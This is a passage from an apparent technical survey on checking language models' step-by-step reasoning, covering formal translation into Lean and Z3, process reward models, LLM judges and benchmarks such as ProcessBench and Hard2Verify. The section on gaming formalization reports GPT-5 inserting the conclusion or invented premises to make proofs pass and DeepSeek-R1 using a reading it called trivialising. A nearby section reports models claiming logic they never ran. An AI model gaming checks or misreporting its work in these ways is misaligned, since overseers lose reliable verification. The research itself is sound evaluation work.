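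The builders also repeated the test of the specialised translators with a program that corrupted steps by fixed rules, such as changing the last number. The four translators kept the same ranking on every dataset, but Goedel produced 9 to 11 percentage points more provable theorems from the rule-based corruptions on the three harder datasets. The builders attribute this to cruder errors being easier to notice and repair. Some of the increase may instead come from the occasional corruption that leaves a statement true, as when "17 is odd" becomes "13 is odd". An accurate translator would make such statements provable without correcting anything.

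### A lower bound on unfaithfulness

If Lean accepts a proof that a correct step is false, the translation must have introduced an error. If Lean accepts a proof of a corrupted step, the translation must have removed one. The benchmark combines these cases with outright failures to produce a valid theorem:

unfaithfulness ≥ ½ × false-negative rate + ½ × false-positive rate + failure rate

The false-negative rate is the share of correct steps whose translation the prover refuted. The false-positive rate is the share of corrupted steps whose translation it proved. Each has a weight of one half because each kind of step makes up half the data. An invented example with 100 steps of each kind shows the calculation:

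| Outcome | Correct steps | Corrupted steps |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 75 | 20 |
| Refuted | 4 | 55 |
| Neither | 15 | 19 |
| No valid theorem | 6 | 6 |

The bound is 2% + 10% + 6% = 18%. In other words, at least 36 of the 200 translations were unfaithful or failed.

The true figure may be higher, because translations in the "Neither" row may also be wrong, and a stronger prover might expose them. The bound also misses translations that change a step's meaning without changing the verdict. For example, the bound would be zero for a translator that wrote 1 = 1 for every correct step and 1 = 2 for every wrong one.

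The combined score can favour the wrong translator for checking a chain of thought. Suppose a second translator has a false-negative rate of 12%, a false-positive rate of 4% and a failure rate of 14%. Its bound is 6% + 2% + 14% = 22%, which is worse than 18%. But it lets through only a fifth as many false steps as the translator in the table, so it might be better for catching errors. The false-positive rate can also be misleadingly low, because when the prover can't settle a garbled theorem, the false step counts as neither proved nor refuted.

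### Why the best specialised translator corrected the most errors

Of the four specialised translators, Goedel had the lowest false-negative rate and the best combined score. It was the only one to fail on fewer than 10% of steps in the three harder datasets. On those datasets it preserved more correct steps than the others, but it also repaired more false ones, which gave it the highest false-positive rate. On the grade-school problems, all four repaired false steps at high rates.

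This is probably because their training rewards theorems that Lean can prove. If every training example is a true statement, a false theorem is always a mistranslation, so a model that changes its output towards something true will usually improve it. The same tendency makes a checker unreliable, because the model also corrects mistakes in the original solution. Choosing a translator by the share of its theorems that a prover can prove may therefore favor the one that hides the most errors. For the same reason, some of the 25,017 steps that Safe proved may have been false as originally written.

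All four general models silently corrected fewer errors than the specialised ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also had better combined scores than Goedel on every dataset. Size probably helped, since the specialised models have only seven or eight billion parameters and Herald can read only short inputs. The general models' prompt may also have helped. It included an instruction not to correct mathematical errors and two examples of false statements translated exactly as written. Users can copy that prompt, but the examples from GPT-5.2, Qwen Plus and Claude Opus 4.7 above show that the instruction doesn't always work.

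### Premises that the text doesn't contain

A mathematical step usually comes with established definitions, but the translator of a puzzle or a contract has to invent the vocabulary and write every premise, which leaves more room for error. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tests whether models exploit this freedom. It counts a model as gaming the task if an unfaithful translation lets a proof compile that would fail under a faithful one, whether or not the model intended to deceive.

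Researchers gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems and ran each test three times. In the main test, the model wrote the premises, the conclusion and the proof in Lean in one pass, and could answer "uncertain" if it could prove neither the conclusion nor its negation. In other versions, it had to prove a specified answer or report failure. Some prompts also included a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

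Between 87% and 99% of the programs compiled, and the models mostly reported failure instead of forcing a proof. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as a judge, reviewed 124 wrong verdicts from these tests and judged the translation faithful in 95. The unfaithful share was 35% with the hint and 16% without it.

A further check is to ask the model to prove both answers. If it proves a claim true in one run and false in another, either a translation is wrong or the premises contradict each other. On FOLIO, a set of 203 problems, both proofs succeeded for 7 to 11 problems, depending on the model and prompt. Most of these had contradictory premises in the dataset itself, and removing them left at most four. The result was less reassuring on the other 100 problems, where the judge attributed 27 cases of conflicting proofs to unfaithful translation and 33 to faults in the questions.

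A division of labour made matters worse. In a two-stage version, the model first wrote the premises and conclusion, and then had to prove the conclusion without changing them. GPT-5 added premises at the second stage in 107 of 909 runs. The judge classified 105 of these additions:

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| General knowledge missing from the text | 17 |
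| An invented premise | 13 |
| A premise that created a contradiction | 12 |
| Other changes | 2 |
| Nothing unfaithful | 2 |

GPT-5 tended to add premises after failed proof attempts. Its wrong true-or-false verdicts on FOLIO rose from 21 in the one-pass test to 111, and in 90 of those the correct answer was "uncertain".

These additions are easy to catch, because a program can compare the premises before and after the proof and reject any change. The checks on the Riemann hypothesis proof included a similar comparison. DeepSeek-R1's errors were harder to find, because it sometimes mistranslated the premises at the first stage but almost never changed them at the second, so a comparison would show no difference.

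GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 mishandled one FOLIO problem in different ways. A premise gave the place where someone had won, but the conclusion was about the event they had won, so the argument needed a rule connecting the two. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, couldn't finish the proof and added the conclusion as a premise, though it then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about the event. It wrote in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", but used it anyway and reported the conclusion as true.

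An LLM judge can miss such changes. In another problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the judge didn't notice. The low rate of gaming that Kim and colleagues found therefore depends partly on what their judge could detect.

### Assumptions added and lost in contracts

With legal text, people may also disagree about which unstated assumptions are legitimate. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) used a dataset of clauses from non-disclosure agreements, each paired with a claim that the clause may entail, contradict or leave open ("neutral"). The original labels followed ordinary legal interpretation. When the team relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, 71 changed from entailed to neutral and 14 from neutral to entailed.

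For example, one clause allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. The claim is that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those *stated in the agreement*. This follows only if the agreement states the purpose of disclosure. A lawyer might assume that it does, but a solver can't derive the claim unless someone adds that assumption as a premise.

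Two annotators agreed on 81% of labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were about whether a claim was entailed or neutral. Whether an assumption counts as "missing" is therefore partly a matter of judgement, and the examiner needs to set a rule in advance, as with a sign convention.

Five models then translated the clauses and claims into logic, with instructions to write out any assumptions. Z3 classified each translation, and so did the model that wrote it. In the table, a lost entailment is a claim that follows from the clause but that Z3 classified as neutral. An added entailment is a neutral claim that Z3 classified as entailed.

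| Model | Accuracy, model's verdict | Accuracy, Z3's verdict | Lost entailments | Added entailments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0% | 74.5% | 5.4% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.1% | 48.3% | 14.9% | 12.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.3% | 60.3% | 18.1% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2% | 45.3% | 21.5% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 42.1% | 27.3% | 11.3% |

Always choosing the most common label would score 48%, and for two of the models the solver's verdicts scored lower than that. Z3 correctly derived the consequences of the formulas it was given, but some formulas had missing or invented premises, so the mistakes of legal interpretation were in the formulas. All five models' translations lost entailments more often than they added them.

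The models' own verdicts were more accurate than the solver's, although both came from the same formulas. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models using assumptions that the formulas don't contain. They also found that models reported classifications as if they had run the logic when they hadn't. Such a verdict may be right, but it lacks the solver's guarantees.

The direction of the errors is better supported than their exact percentages. DeepSeek's errors in the version without Z3 add up to 45.4%, but its reported accuracy implies an error rate of only 35.8%.

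### Translating each step twice

SymDiag's check for translation errors, which compares two encodings of each step, raised the share of programs that passed from 53.4% to 81.4%.

That increase measures how often the pipeline produces a program that passes, and a silently corrected program can pass too. Showing a gain in faithfulness would require comparing the programs with the sentences. The two measures can diverge. When the developers of a different system allowed GPT-4o three rounds of repairs instead of two, the share of programs that ran rose from 97.4% to 97.8%, but the share of correct answers fell from 45.7% to 36.5%. With only 230 questions, some of that fall may be chance.

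Two encodings help most when their errors are independent. Suppose a translator silently corrects 20% of false steps. Two independent translations would both correct the same false step only 4% of the time. But both translations are likely to correct an obvious slip in the same way, so the real figure could be close to 20%. If a solution has i1 = +1 A, but the mesh equations just above it give −1 A, both encodings may well contain −1 and agree. Using two different models should reduce the overlap, but can't remove it if both models learned from the same kind of correct mathematics.

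### Translating the formula back

A round-trip check translates the formula back into a sentence, translates that sentence into a second formula, and tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, applied it to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did the translations. Z3 tested equivalence by searching for a case where one formula is true and the other false.

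Before repair, 45% to 67% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the area of law. When a rule failed, a model found the first incorrect translation, rewrote it and redid the later ones, up to three times. This raised the pass rate to between 79% and 86%. When Claude located the errors in GPT-5.2's translations, the pass rate reached 91% for traffic law and 95% for wildlife law.

A pass is some evidence of faithfulness. The team used a small language model to compare each original rule with the sentence that came back. Before repair, it found that the meaning had drifted in 15% of the rules that passed and 24% of those that failed. About 16% of the rules that passed after repair still showed drift. The comparison model is itself unreliable on legal wording, so one of the team also read 25 rules without seeing the verdicts:

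| Round trip | Faithful | One detail wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 13 | 1 |
| Failed | 8 | 3 |

The difference is in the expected direction, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Eight of the 11 failures were false alarms, because a good first formula can still fail if either later translation is wrong.

The method has a gap that matters for checking solutions. After the first translation, the equivalence test never uses the original text again. If a solution contains the step "i1 = +1 A", the round trip could go like this:

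1. The translator silently corrects the step and writes i1 = −1.
2. The formula becomes the sentence "The current i1 is −1 A."
3. That sentence becomes i1 = −1.

The formulas match and the wrong step passes. The same happens if the first translation drops a condition, because the later translations can't recover it. Comparing the returned sentence with the original would fix this, since the change from +1 to −1 is easy to see there. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge the limitation, but they made that comparison only to analyse their results, so it didn't affect which rules passed.

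### Writing many translations and discarding some

In *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes up to 20 plans for translating a problem and then a program for each plan. A solver runs the programs. Each problem is multiple-choice with exactly one correct option, so the system discards any program that allows no option or more than one. The remaining programs vote on the answer.

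The hardest test used 230 logic puzzles from the US law school admission exam. With 20 programs per puzzle, GPT-4 scored 45.1% without the filter that discards programs and 78.4% with it. Without the filter, going from 10 to 20 programs gained less than a point. The filter thus removes many bad translations that voting alone can't overcome.

Some bad translations still get through. GPT-4 failed on 51 puzzles in the error analysis. On 19, the system gave no answer because it had discarded every program. On the other 32, it gave a wrong answer from programs that had passed the filter, so about one answer in seven was wrong. In half of those 32 cases, a correct program had also passed but lost the vote.

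For the two-loop circuit, an equivalent filter would require the translated equations to have exactly one solution. It would reject a translation that left out a mesh equation, because infinitely many pairs of currents would then fit. But it would accept one that reversed the sign of the 20 V source, because those equations still have a single solution, with i1 = 7 A. An invented premise can also help a bad translation pass the filter by giving an open question a unique answer.

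The filter is harder to apply to the steps of a chain of thought. It works on multiple-choice questions because one option must be correct, but a step makes a single claim, which may be false. Discarding translations until the step becomes provable would favor translations that silently correct its errors.

The method helps newer models less. Kimi-K2.5 scored 95.7% on the puzzles with ordinary written reasoning and 95.4% with 10 filtered programs. DeepSeek-R1 still improved, from 83.0% to 93.8%. These results are for solving puzzles, so they don't establish how well the filter would detect mistakes in someone else's solution.

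An examiner can use FaithformBench's method to measure the false acceptance rate directly. The examiner takes solutions known to be correct, introduces an error into one step of each, and counts how many of the altered steps pass. If none of 60 passes, the 95% upper limit on the false acceptance rate for errors of that kind is about 5%. The planted errors should resemble the ones models make, such as a reversed current or a source with the wrong polarity, because a translator may repair an obvious arithmetic slip more often than a plausible sign error.

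## Checking steps with a trained or prompted model

A language model can judge a step written in ordinary prose, without anyone first translating it into a formula. This is the only practical way to check some steps. A solution to the two-loop circuit might choose nodal analysis because it needs one equation instead of two. Z3 can check the equation, but not whether the choice was sensible or whether the problem allowed it. Another solution might correctly find that the shared resistor dissipates 36 W when the problem asked only for v. A symbolic solver passes that irrelevant step because it follows from its premises.

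### Training a process reward model

To build a process reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and train it on solutions whose steps carry labels, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The model gives step i a score rᵢ between 0 and 1, which serves as its estimate of the probability that the step is correct. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, where yᵢ is the label:

L = −Σ [yᵢ ln rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − rᵢ)]

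A correct step therefore adds −ln rᵢ to the loss and a wrong one adds −ln(1 − rᵢ). Here is the calculation for a three-step solution with invented scores:

| Step | Label | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 i1 − 4 i2 = 10 and −4 i1 + 6 i2 = −20 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Therefore 10 i1 = −10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Therefore i1 = +1 A | 0 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The total loss is about 0.51. If the model had scored the third step 0.80, the loss from that step alone would have been 1.61, so training adjusts the model most where it is confidently wrong.

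A checker then needs a threshold to turn scores into verdicts. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses 0.5. The first step that scores below this is the predicted error, and a solution with no such step passes. In the example, the predicted error is the third step.

### Where the labels come from

People can label the steps, as they did for PRM800K, a dataset of solutions to competition problems. Human labeling is slow and expensive, and experts often disagree about hard problems.

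A cheaper method samples continuations. A language model receives the problem and the solution up to a given step, and finishes it n times. The step's score is the share of continuations that reach the reference answer:

q = (number of continuations with the correct final answer) / n

Suppose eight continuations start from the wrong line i1 = +1 A and solve for v. Six use the correct relation v = 10 − 2 i1 and get 8 V. Two make a second sign error, write v = 10 + 2 i1 and get 12 V, which is the reference answer. The wrong step scores 2/8 = 0.25. A developer who counts a step as correct if any continuation succeeds would label it 1.

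The method can also give a low score to a correct step if the problem is too hard for the model to finish. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that such labels measure whether a step could lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. The computation also adds up. At eight continuations per step, a common number, the three-step solution needs 24.

### FoVer: labels from Z3 and Isabelle

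Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, get their labels from symbolic solvers. Their method, FoVer, avoids translating prose steps because the solutions it labels are in formal notation from the start. It has two stages:

1. A language model solves a formal problem step by step. If the output isn't valid notation, the model tries again.
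2. A solver tests each step separately and labels it correct or incorrect.

Take a problem with three premises: A implies B, B implies C, and A is true. The model has to show C, and writes two steps:

- From "A implies B" and A, conclude B.
- From B and "A implies B", conclude C.

Z3 applies the entailment test described earlier to each step. The first step passes and the second fails. C does follow from the problem's premises, but the second step cites the wrong premise instead of "B implies C".

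For arithmetic, FoVer uses Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean. Isabelle normally stops at the first error, which would leave the later steps unlabelled. Kamoi and colleagues therefore run it once per step and replace the proofs of all the other steps with the keyword `sorry`, which makes Isabelle accept a statement without proof. Each label then shows whether a step is sound, assuming the others are sound.

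The resulting dataset has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote the solutions, and the team trained the same two models on the labels.

Mistranslation does less harm here than in the methods of the previous section, because the training only needs labels for whether each step follows from the formal premises. The arithmetic theorems come from word problems that a model translated, sometimes badly. In one, a person's age in 2010 is their current age plus (2010 − 2022 + 2005), which makes no sense, but Isabelle still correctly rejects the step that replaces the bracket with 83.

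The table compares each model before and after training on formal steps, mainly to test whether the training makes it better at judging prose. AUROC is the chance, in per cent, that a randomly chosen correct step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 50. In the other tests, the model chose among seven solutions to each problem, and each solution's score was that of its lowest-scoring step.

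| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on ProcessBench | 67.4 → 77.3 | 75.9 → 85.8 |
| Correct choices, mathematics | 53.0% → 54.7% | 64.8% → 66.2% |
| Correct choices, logic in prose | 48.9% → 50.6% | 54.2% → 56.6% |
| Correct choices, schedules, object tracking and word sorting | 74.0% → 80.0% | 69.7% → 70.7% |

Both models became clearly better at telling good steps from bad ones. The gains in choosing solutions were mostly small, partly because better scores can't help when the seven solutions are all wrong or all right. The ProcessBench comparison is with untrained models, so it doesn't show that solver labels are better than human ones for mathematics. The benefit may also shrink as models improve. For the newer Qwen 3 4B, average accuracy over five tasks rose only from 86.5% to 87.2%.

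Training on exact logic can also make a model too strict. One solution rounded 5.444… to 5.44 while looking for a whole number between 4.2 and 5.44. The rounding was harmless, but training lowered the step's score from 1.00 to 0.68. That still passes a threshold of 0.5, but the lower score could rank a sound solution below a worse one without rounding. Rounding is common in circuit solutions, so a developer would need to add examples of acceptable rounding to the training data.

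*Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024) preceded FoVer and trained a verifier on the location of the first error reported by Lean's compiler. In both cases, the trained model only predicts what a solver would decide. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that any such learned verifier is opaque and open to gaming, and uses programmed checks on each step instead. When a rule can settle a step, running the rule is safer than asking a model trained to imitate it. *Beyond Outcome Verification* also uses programmed checks to assess bias in medical studies, where published guidelines set out the decision rules.

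### Prompting a judge, with and without the solution

An LLM judge needs no special training. Its prompt contains the problem, the solution with numbered steps, and instructions either to label every step or to name the first wrong one. By convention, an answer of −1 means there is no error.

Without a reference, the judge has to work out what each step should have been. A reference answer shows whether the final result is right, but not where a wrong solution failed. It can also mislead the judge. If sign errors cancel and the solution still reaches the reference answer of 12 V, the judge may check the steps less carefully. A full reference solution gives the judge intermediate results to compare with those in the solution.

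Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, measured how much a reference solution helps. They gave six models wrong solutions to 1,002 grade-school problems and 2,077 harder ones from PRM800K, and asked for the first wrong step. In a third version of the test, the model first rewrote the reference solution to follow the student's method, and then used this corrected version for comparison. The table gives the share of first errors that four of the models located:

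| Model | Grade school: no reference | With reference | With corrected version | PRM800K: no reference | With reference | With corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 65% | 39% | 44% | 49% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 55% | 64% | 64% | 43% | 50% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50% | 62% | 65% | 24% | 40% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45% | 30% | 19% | 22% | 29% | 21% |
| Random guess | 18% | | | 10% | | |

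Even with the reference solution, the best model missed more than a third of the errors on the easy set and half on the hard one. These models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but the reason for the difficulty still applies, which is that a reference often uses a different method from the solution being checked. If the reference for the two-loop circuit uses nodal analysis, it contains no i1 or i2, so a judge has no line to compare with i1 = +1 A. A corrected version of the solution would keep the mesh equations and show −1 A at the same point.

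The correction can go wrong too. In one problem, James will be 35 in five years, and Matt will then be twice his age. The student wrote 2(x + 5) = 35, where x is Matt's current age, which makes Matt half as old as James. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, which could solve the problem correctly on its own, left this mistake in its corrected version, derived x = 30, and then changed x to 65 to match the reference answer.

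That example fits a wider pattern. Whether a model could solve a problem had little to do with whether it located the error in a student's solution. The type of error mattered more. When a student had misunderstood the question, models tended to place the error in a later step. Every solution in the test was wrong, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would reject a correct one.

### ProcessBench and the first-error score

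ProcessBench measures both. For a wrong solution, the verifier must name exactly the first wrong step. For a correct one, it must report no error. The score is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies:

F1 = 2 × a_wrong × a_correct / (a_wrong + a_correct)

Pandit and colleagues call this score balanced F1 to distinguish it from the usual F1, which combines precision and recall. A verifier that passes everything has a_correct = 100% and a_wrong = 0%, so it scores 0. The false rejection rate is 1 − a_correct. The false acceptance rate is at most 1 − a_wrong, because 1 − a_wrong also includes wrong solutions that the verifier rejected at the wrong step.

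In 2024, Zheng and colleagues introduced the ProcessBench benchmark and found that process reward models did poorly on its harder problems and that prompted general models usually did better. A later reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, reached an average F1 score of 78.3 on the benchmark.

The most recent scores, from September 2026, cover only the 400 solutions to grade-school problems. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, got their best result with the model DeepSeek-V3.2:

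| Method | Correct solutions passed | First errors located | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole solution once | 79.3% | 80.7% | 80.0 |
| Check blocks of steps in order | 95.3% | 79.7% | 86.8 |
| PRO | 95.3% | 80.7% | 87.4 |

Checking steps in order cut false rejections to 5%, from about 21% with a single reading. The single-reading result came from a public leaderboard, so some of the gap may be due to different setups.

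PRO, the team's own method, addresses errors that stay hidden until later steps. Suppose a solution reverses the sign of the 20 V source in a mesh equation and gets i1 = 7 A and i2 = 8 A. A judge may miss the wrong sign and notice a problem only several steps later, when the solution computes the middle node's potential as −4 V from the left branch and 36 V from the right. PRO therefore checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether it supports the next. When the two checks disagree, it examines smaller pieces of the reasoning. It then repairs up to five suspect steps, one at a time, and ranks them partly by whether repairing each one removes the inconsistency.

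On the grade-school problems, PRO located only two more first errors than checking in order did. Its advantage was larger on long chains. In a synthetic addition task with Llama 3.3 70B, the two methods were about equal on the shortest problems, but on the longest, PRO scored 56.5% and checking in order scored 46.6%. On medical reasoning with Qwen2.5-32B, PRO located more first errors than checking in order did (40% compared with 28%) but passed fewer correct solutions (71% compared with 82%).

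### Harder proofs: Hard2Verify

The 2025 benchmark Hard2Verify tests verifiers on 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps. A step fails if its justification is inadequate or it builds on an earlier mistake. ProcessBench, by contrast, leaves steps after the first error unlabelled.

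These are the balanced F1 scores for naming the first error and for labelling every step:

| Verifier | First error | Every step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 85.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 60.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 83.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.3 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 37.3 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.5 | 18.4 |

The reward model's score fell by more than half from 78.3 on ProcessBench, and Llama's fell from 58.0 to 2.5. A good ProcessBench score is therefore weak evidence that a verifier can handle difficult proofs.

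Prompting for a label on every step and taking the first "incorrect" as the answer raised GPT-5's first-error score from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini's from 52.5 to 62.8, but lowered the score of a weaker model, Seed-OSS-36B, from 45.2 to 33.6. More reasoning also helped. The step score of gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5 at low effort to 74.6 at high effort. Taking a majority vote over many low-effort runs of the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

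Newer models find more of the errors. In 2026, Barkallah and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini on the same benchmark eight times and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. With an ordinary judge prompt, the model found around 90% of the wrong steps. This figure can't be compared with the balanced F1 scores because it leaves out false alarms, which accumulate over repeated runs. If each run independently had a 3% chance of flagging a given correct step, at least one of eight runs would flag it 22% of the time.

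The paper's own method found about as many errors as the ordinary prompt, with 28% fewer false alarms per proof. A model rewrites the proof as self-contained blocks, each with its premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. It then checks each block separately and, in a final prompt, discards minor objections. Rewriting can change a proof's meaning, as autoformalization can, so the method also compares the rewritten proof with the original.

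Research mathematics is harder still. The team collected 100 papers whose authors had later corrected a known error. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the errors. In a smaller test with GPT-5.5 and 16 proofs reviewed by expert referees, one run of the block method found 66% of the 24 errors and the ordinary prompt found 54%, a difference of about three errors. Another run of GPT-5.5 determined which objections matched the referees', so these figures depend on a model's judgement.

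### The direction of the errors

Plain accuracy can make a lenient judge look good. As *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) notes, if 90% of a model's answers are correct, a rater who accepts every one of them is right 90% of the time. The two balanced scores reveal more. Hard2Verify also reports balanced accuracy A, the plain average of accuracy on correct and on wrong steps. With F as the balanced F1, the two accuracies are

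A ± √(A(A − F))

Claude Sonnet 4 had A = 70.6% and F = 60.4%, which gives 97.5% and 43.7%. Pandit and colleagues report that it overwhelmingly labelled steps correct, so the higher figure is its accuracy on correct steps. The same calculation for other models gives:

| Verifier | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 2.5% |
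| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 2% |

Weak judges thus fail mostly by accepting wrong steps. The models rank as judges in roughly the same order as they do at solving hard problems. This is compatible with the finding by Srivatsa and colleagues that a model's success in solving a particular problem poorly predicts whether it will find the error in a solution to that problem. A stronger model may be a better judge overall and still miss errors in problems it can solve.

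A model judge can miss what a step leaves out, because every sentence in the step may be true. In one Hard2Verify proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro established an equality at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split the argument into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B, acting as the judge, accepted both steps.

Stronger judges overlook flawed reasoning too. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 made relatively few reasoning and structural errors in its own proofs but missed many of these errors when checking proofs. If the prompt simply demands more rigour, the judge might catch more of them, but it could also reject sound proofs. A better prompt would specify what a proof may leave out, or list the cases it has to cover.

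A model may favour its own outputs when it checks reasoning steps. On Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 too caught the smallest share in Gemini's, so those errors may have been harder to see. Some of the gap on correct steps could also reflect differences in how clearly the two models write. GPT-5's acceptance of correct steps varied least with which model had written them. Using a judge from a different developer is an easy precaution, but a much weaker judge would lose more accuracy than the precaution gains.

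**Favouring fluent text.** A polished explanation may persuade a judge to accept a wrong step. To measure this, an examiner could write a polished and a clumsy version of each wrong step and compare how often the judge accepts each version. Neither Hard2Verify nor AdvancedMathBench includes such a comparison, so their false acceptances can't be attributed to style. *Justified or Just Convincing?* proposes a related measure. It sorts answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether a rater judged it correctly before seeing any justification. It then calculates the rater's accuracy after seeing the justification in each group and averages the four results. A justification that persuades the rater to accept a wrong answer lowers the score.

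A judge may also score well without examining the reasoning. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to judge AI agents' work, including their process. Without the record of the agents' actions, the judge still reached an F1 of 0.90 on the questions about process, only 0.07 lower than with it. Some actions leave traces in the final result, and the judge may have guessed others from the agent's closing message. Researchers can test a step judge the same way, by withholding the steps and measuring how far its score falls.

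### Looking inside the model

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) introduce circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV). The methods described so far judge the text that a model wrote, while CRV examines the computation that produced it. A "circuit" here is a group of connected parts inside a neural network that carries out some task, not an electronic circuit.

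The team applied CRV to Llama 3.1 8B in four stages:

1. **Replacing parts of the model.** Each layer of the model contains a block called a multilayer perceptron, whose activity is hard to interpret. The team replaced each block with a transcoder, a network trained to give nearly the same output while using only a few of its many internal features at a time. Some features correspond to recognisable ideas, such as multiplication.
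2. **Tracing influence.** For each written step, a program works backwards from the model's output to the features and input words that contributed most. The result is an attribution graph, in which weighted arrows represent the influence of one part on another.
3. **Summarising the graph.** The program reduces the graph to a list of numbers, including how many features were active, how strongly they influenced the output and how densely they were connected.
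4. **Classifying the step.** A classifier built from decision trees uses these numbers to predict whether the step is correct. The team trained it on labelled steps.

Programs labelled the steps in two artificial tasks, logical expressions and arithmetic. For grade-school word problems, a larger Llama model labelled the steps, and people reviewed a substantial part of the labels. The table's last column gives the share of correct steps that CRV wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of wrong ones.

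| Task | AUROC, CRV | AUROC, best alternative | Correct steps flagged by CRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 75.9 | 58.8 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 | 37% |
| Word problems | 70.2 | 62.6 | 80% |

CRV was better than every method it was compared with on all three tasks, so the graphs contain information about errors. But the comparison only included methods that relied on the model's output probabilities or simpler summaries of its internal state, not a process reward model or an LLM judge.

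CRV also raises too many false alarms to be a practical checker for now. Only 0.2% of steps in the logic task were wrong, so among 10,000 steps, CRV would catch 19 of the 20 wrong ones but also flag about 7,900 correct ones.

The classifier transfers poorly from one task to another. On the word problems, a classifier trained on arithmetic had an AUROC of 57.0, and one trained on logical expressions had 44.4, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together gave 70.6, slightly better than training on word problems alone. A classifier for circuit analysis would therefore probably need labelled circuit solutions.

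The graph, unlike a judge's verdict, can suggest a cause of an error that the team can then test. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the other 7, and answered 105. CRV flagged the multiplication, and the graph pointed to a highly active feature associated with multiplying. When the team set that feature to zero and reran the step, the model added first, got 21, and reached the correct answer of 147. In another case, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature that had been too weak.

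These two repairs are good evidence that the features helped cause those particular errors. They don't show how often such a repair would work, or how often it would damage a correct step. The method also takes too much computation for routine use and requires access to the model's internal workings, which the developers of most leading models don't provide.

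## Sorting failures into kinds of error

Finding the first wrong step does not explain why the model got it wrong, and the remedy depends on the cause. A calculator helps a model that slips in arithmetic, but not one that ignores the declared direction of a current. An examiner can work from a failed answer to a cause in five stages:

1. **Check the reference and the grading.** The reference may be wrong, or the tolerance too strict. In one solution that Skelic and colleagues print, GPT-4o rounded 6806.25/6187.5 to 1.099. The exact value is 1.1, and the grader accepted only errors below 0.001, so the solution failed over a rounding slip.
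2. **Check the translation.** The grading program may have extracted the wrong number, or a formula may not match the sentence it came from. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (2026) separates mistakes made while reconstructing a model's reasoning from misread instructions and wrong inferences. Reconstruction mistakes belong to the checker, so they shouldn't count against the model.
3. **Find the first wrong step**, with a solver, a judge or a person.
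4. **Label that step** with a kind of error, or with "cannot say".
5. **Test the label.** Correct the step, redo everything that depends on it and leave the rest alone. If the answer comes out right, the label accounts for the failure. If it doesn't, the solution contains another error.

### Labels a program can assign

A program can assign three labels without human judgement if it has the solution's answer, equations and definitions of its currents. The two-loop circuit, where the correct clockwise currents are i1 = −1 A and i2 = −4 A, can illustrate all three.

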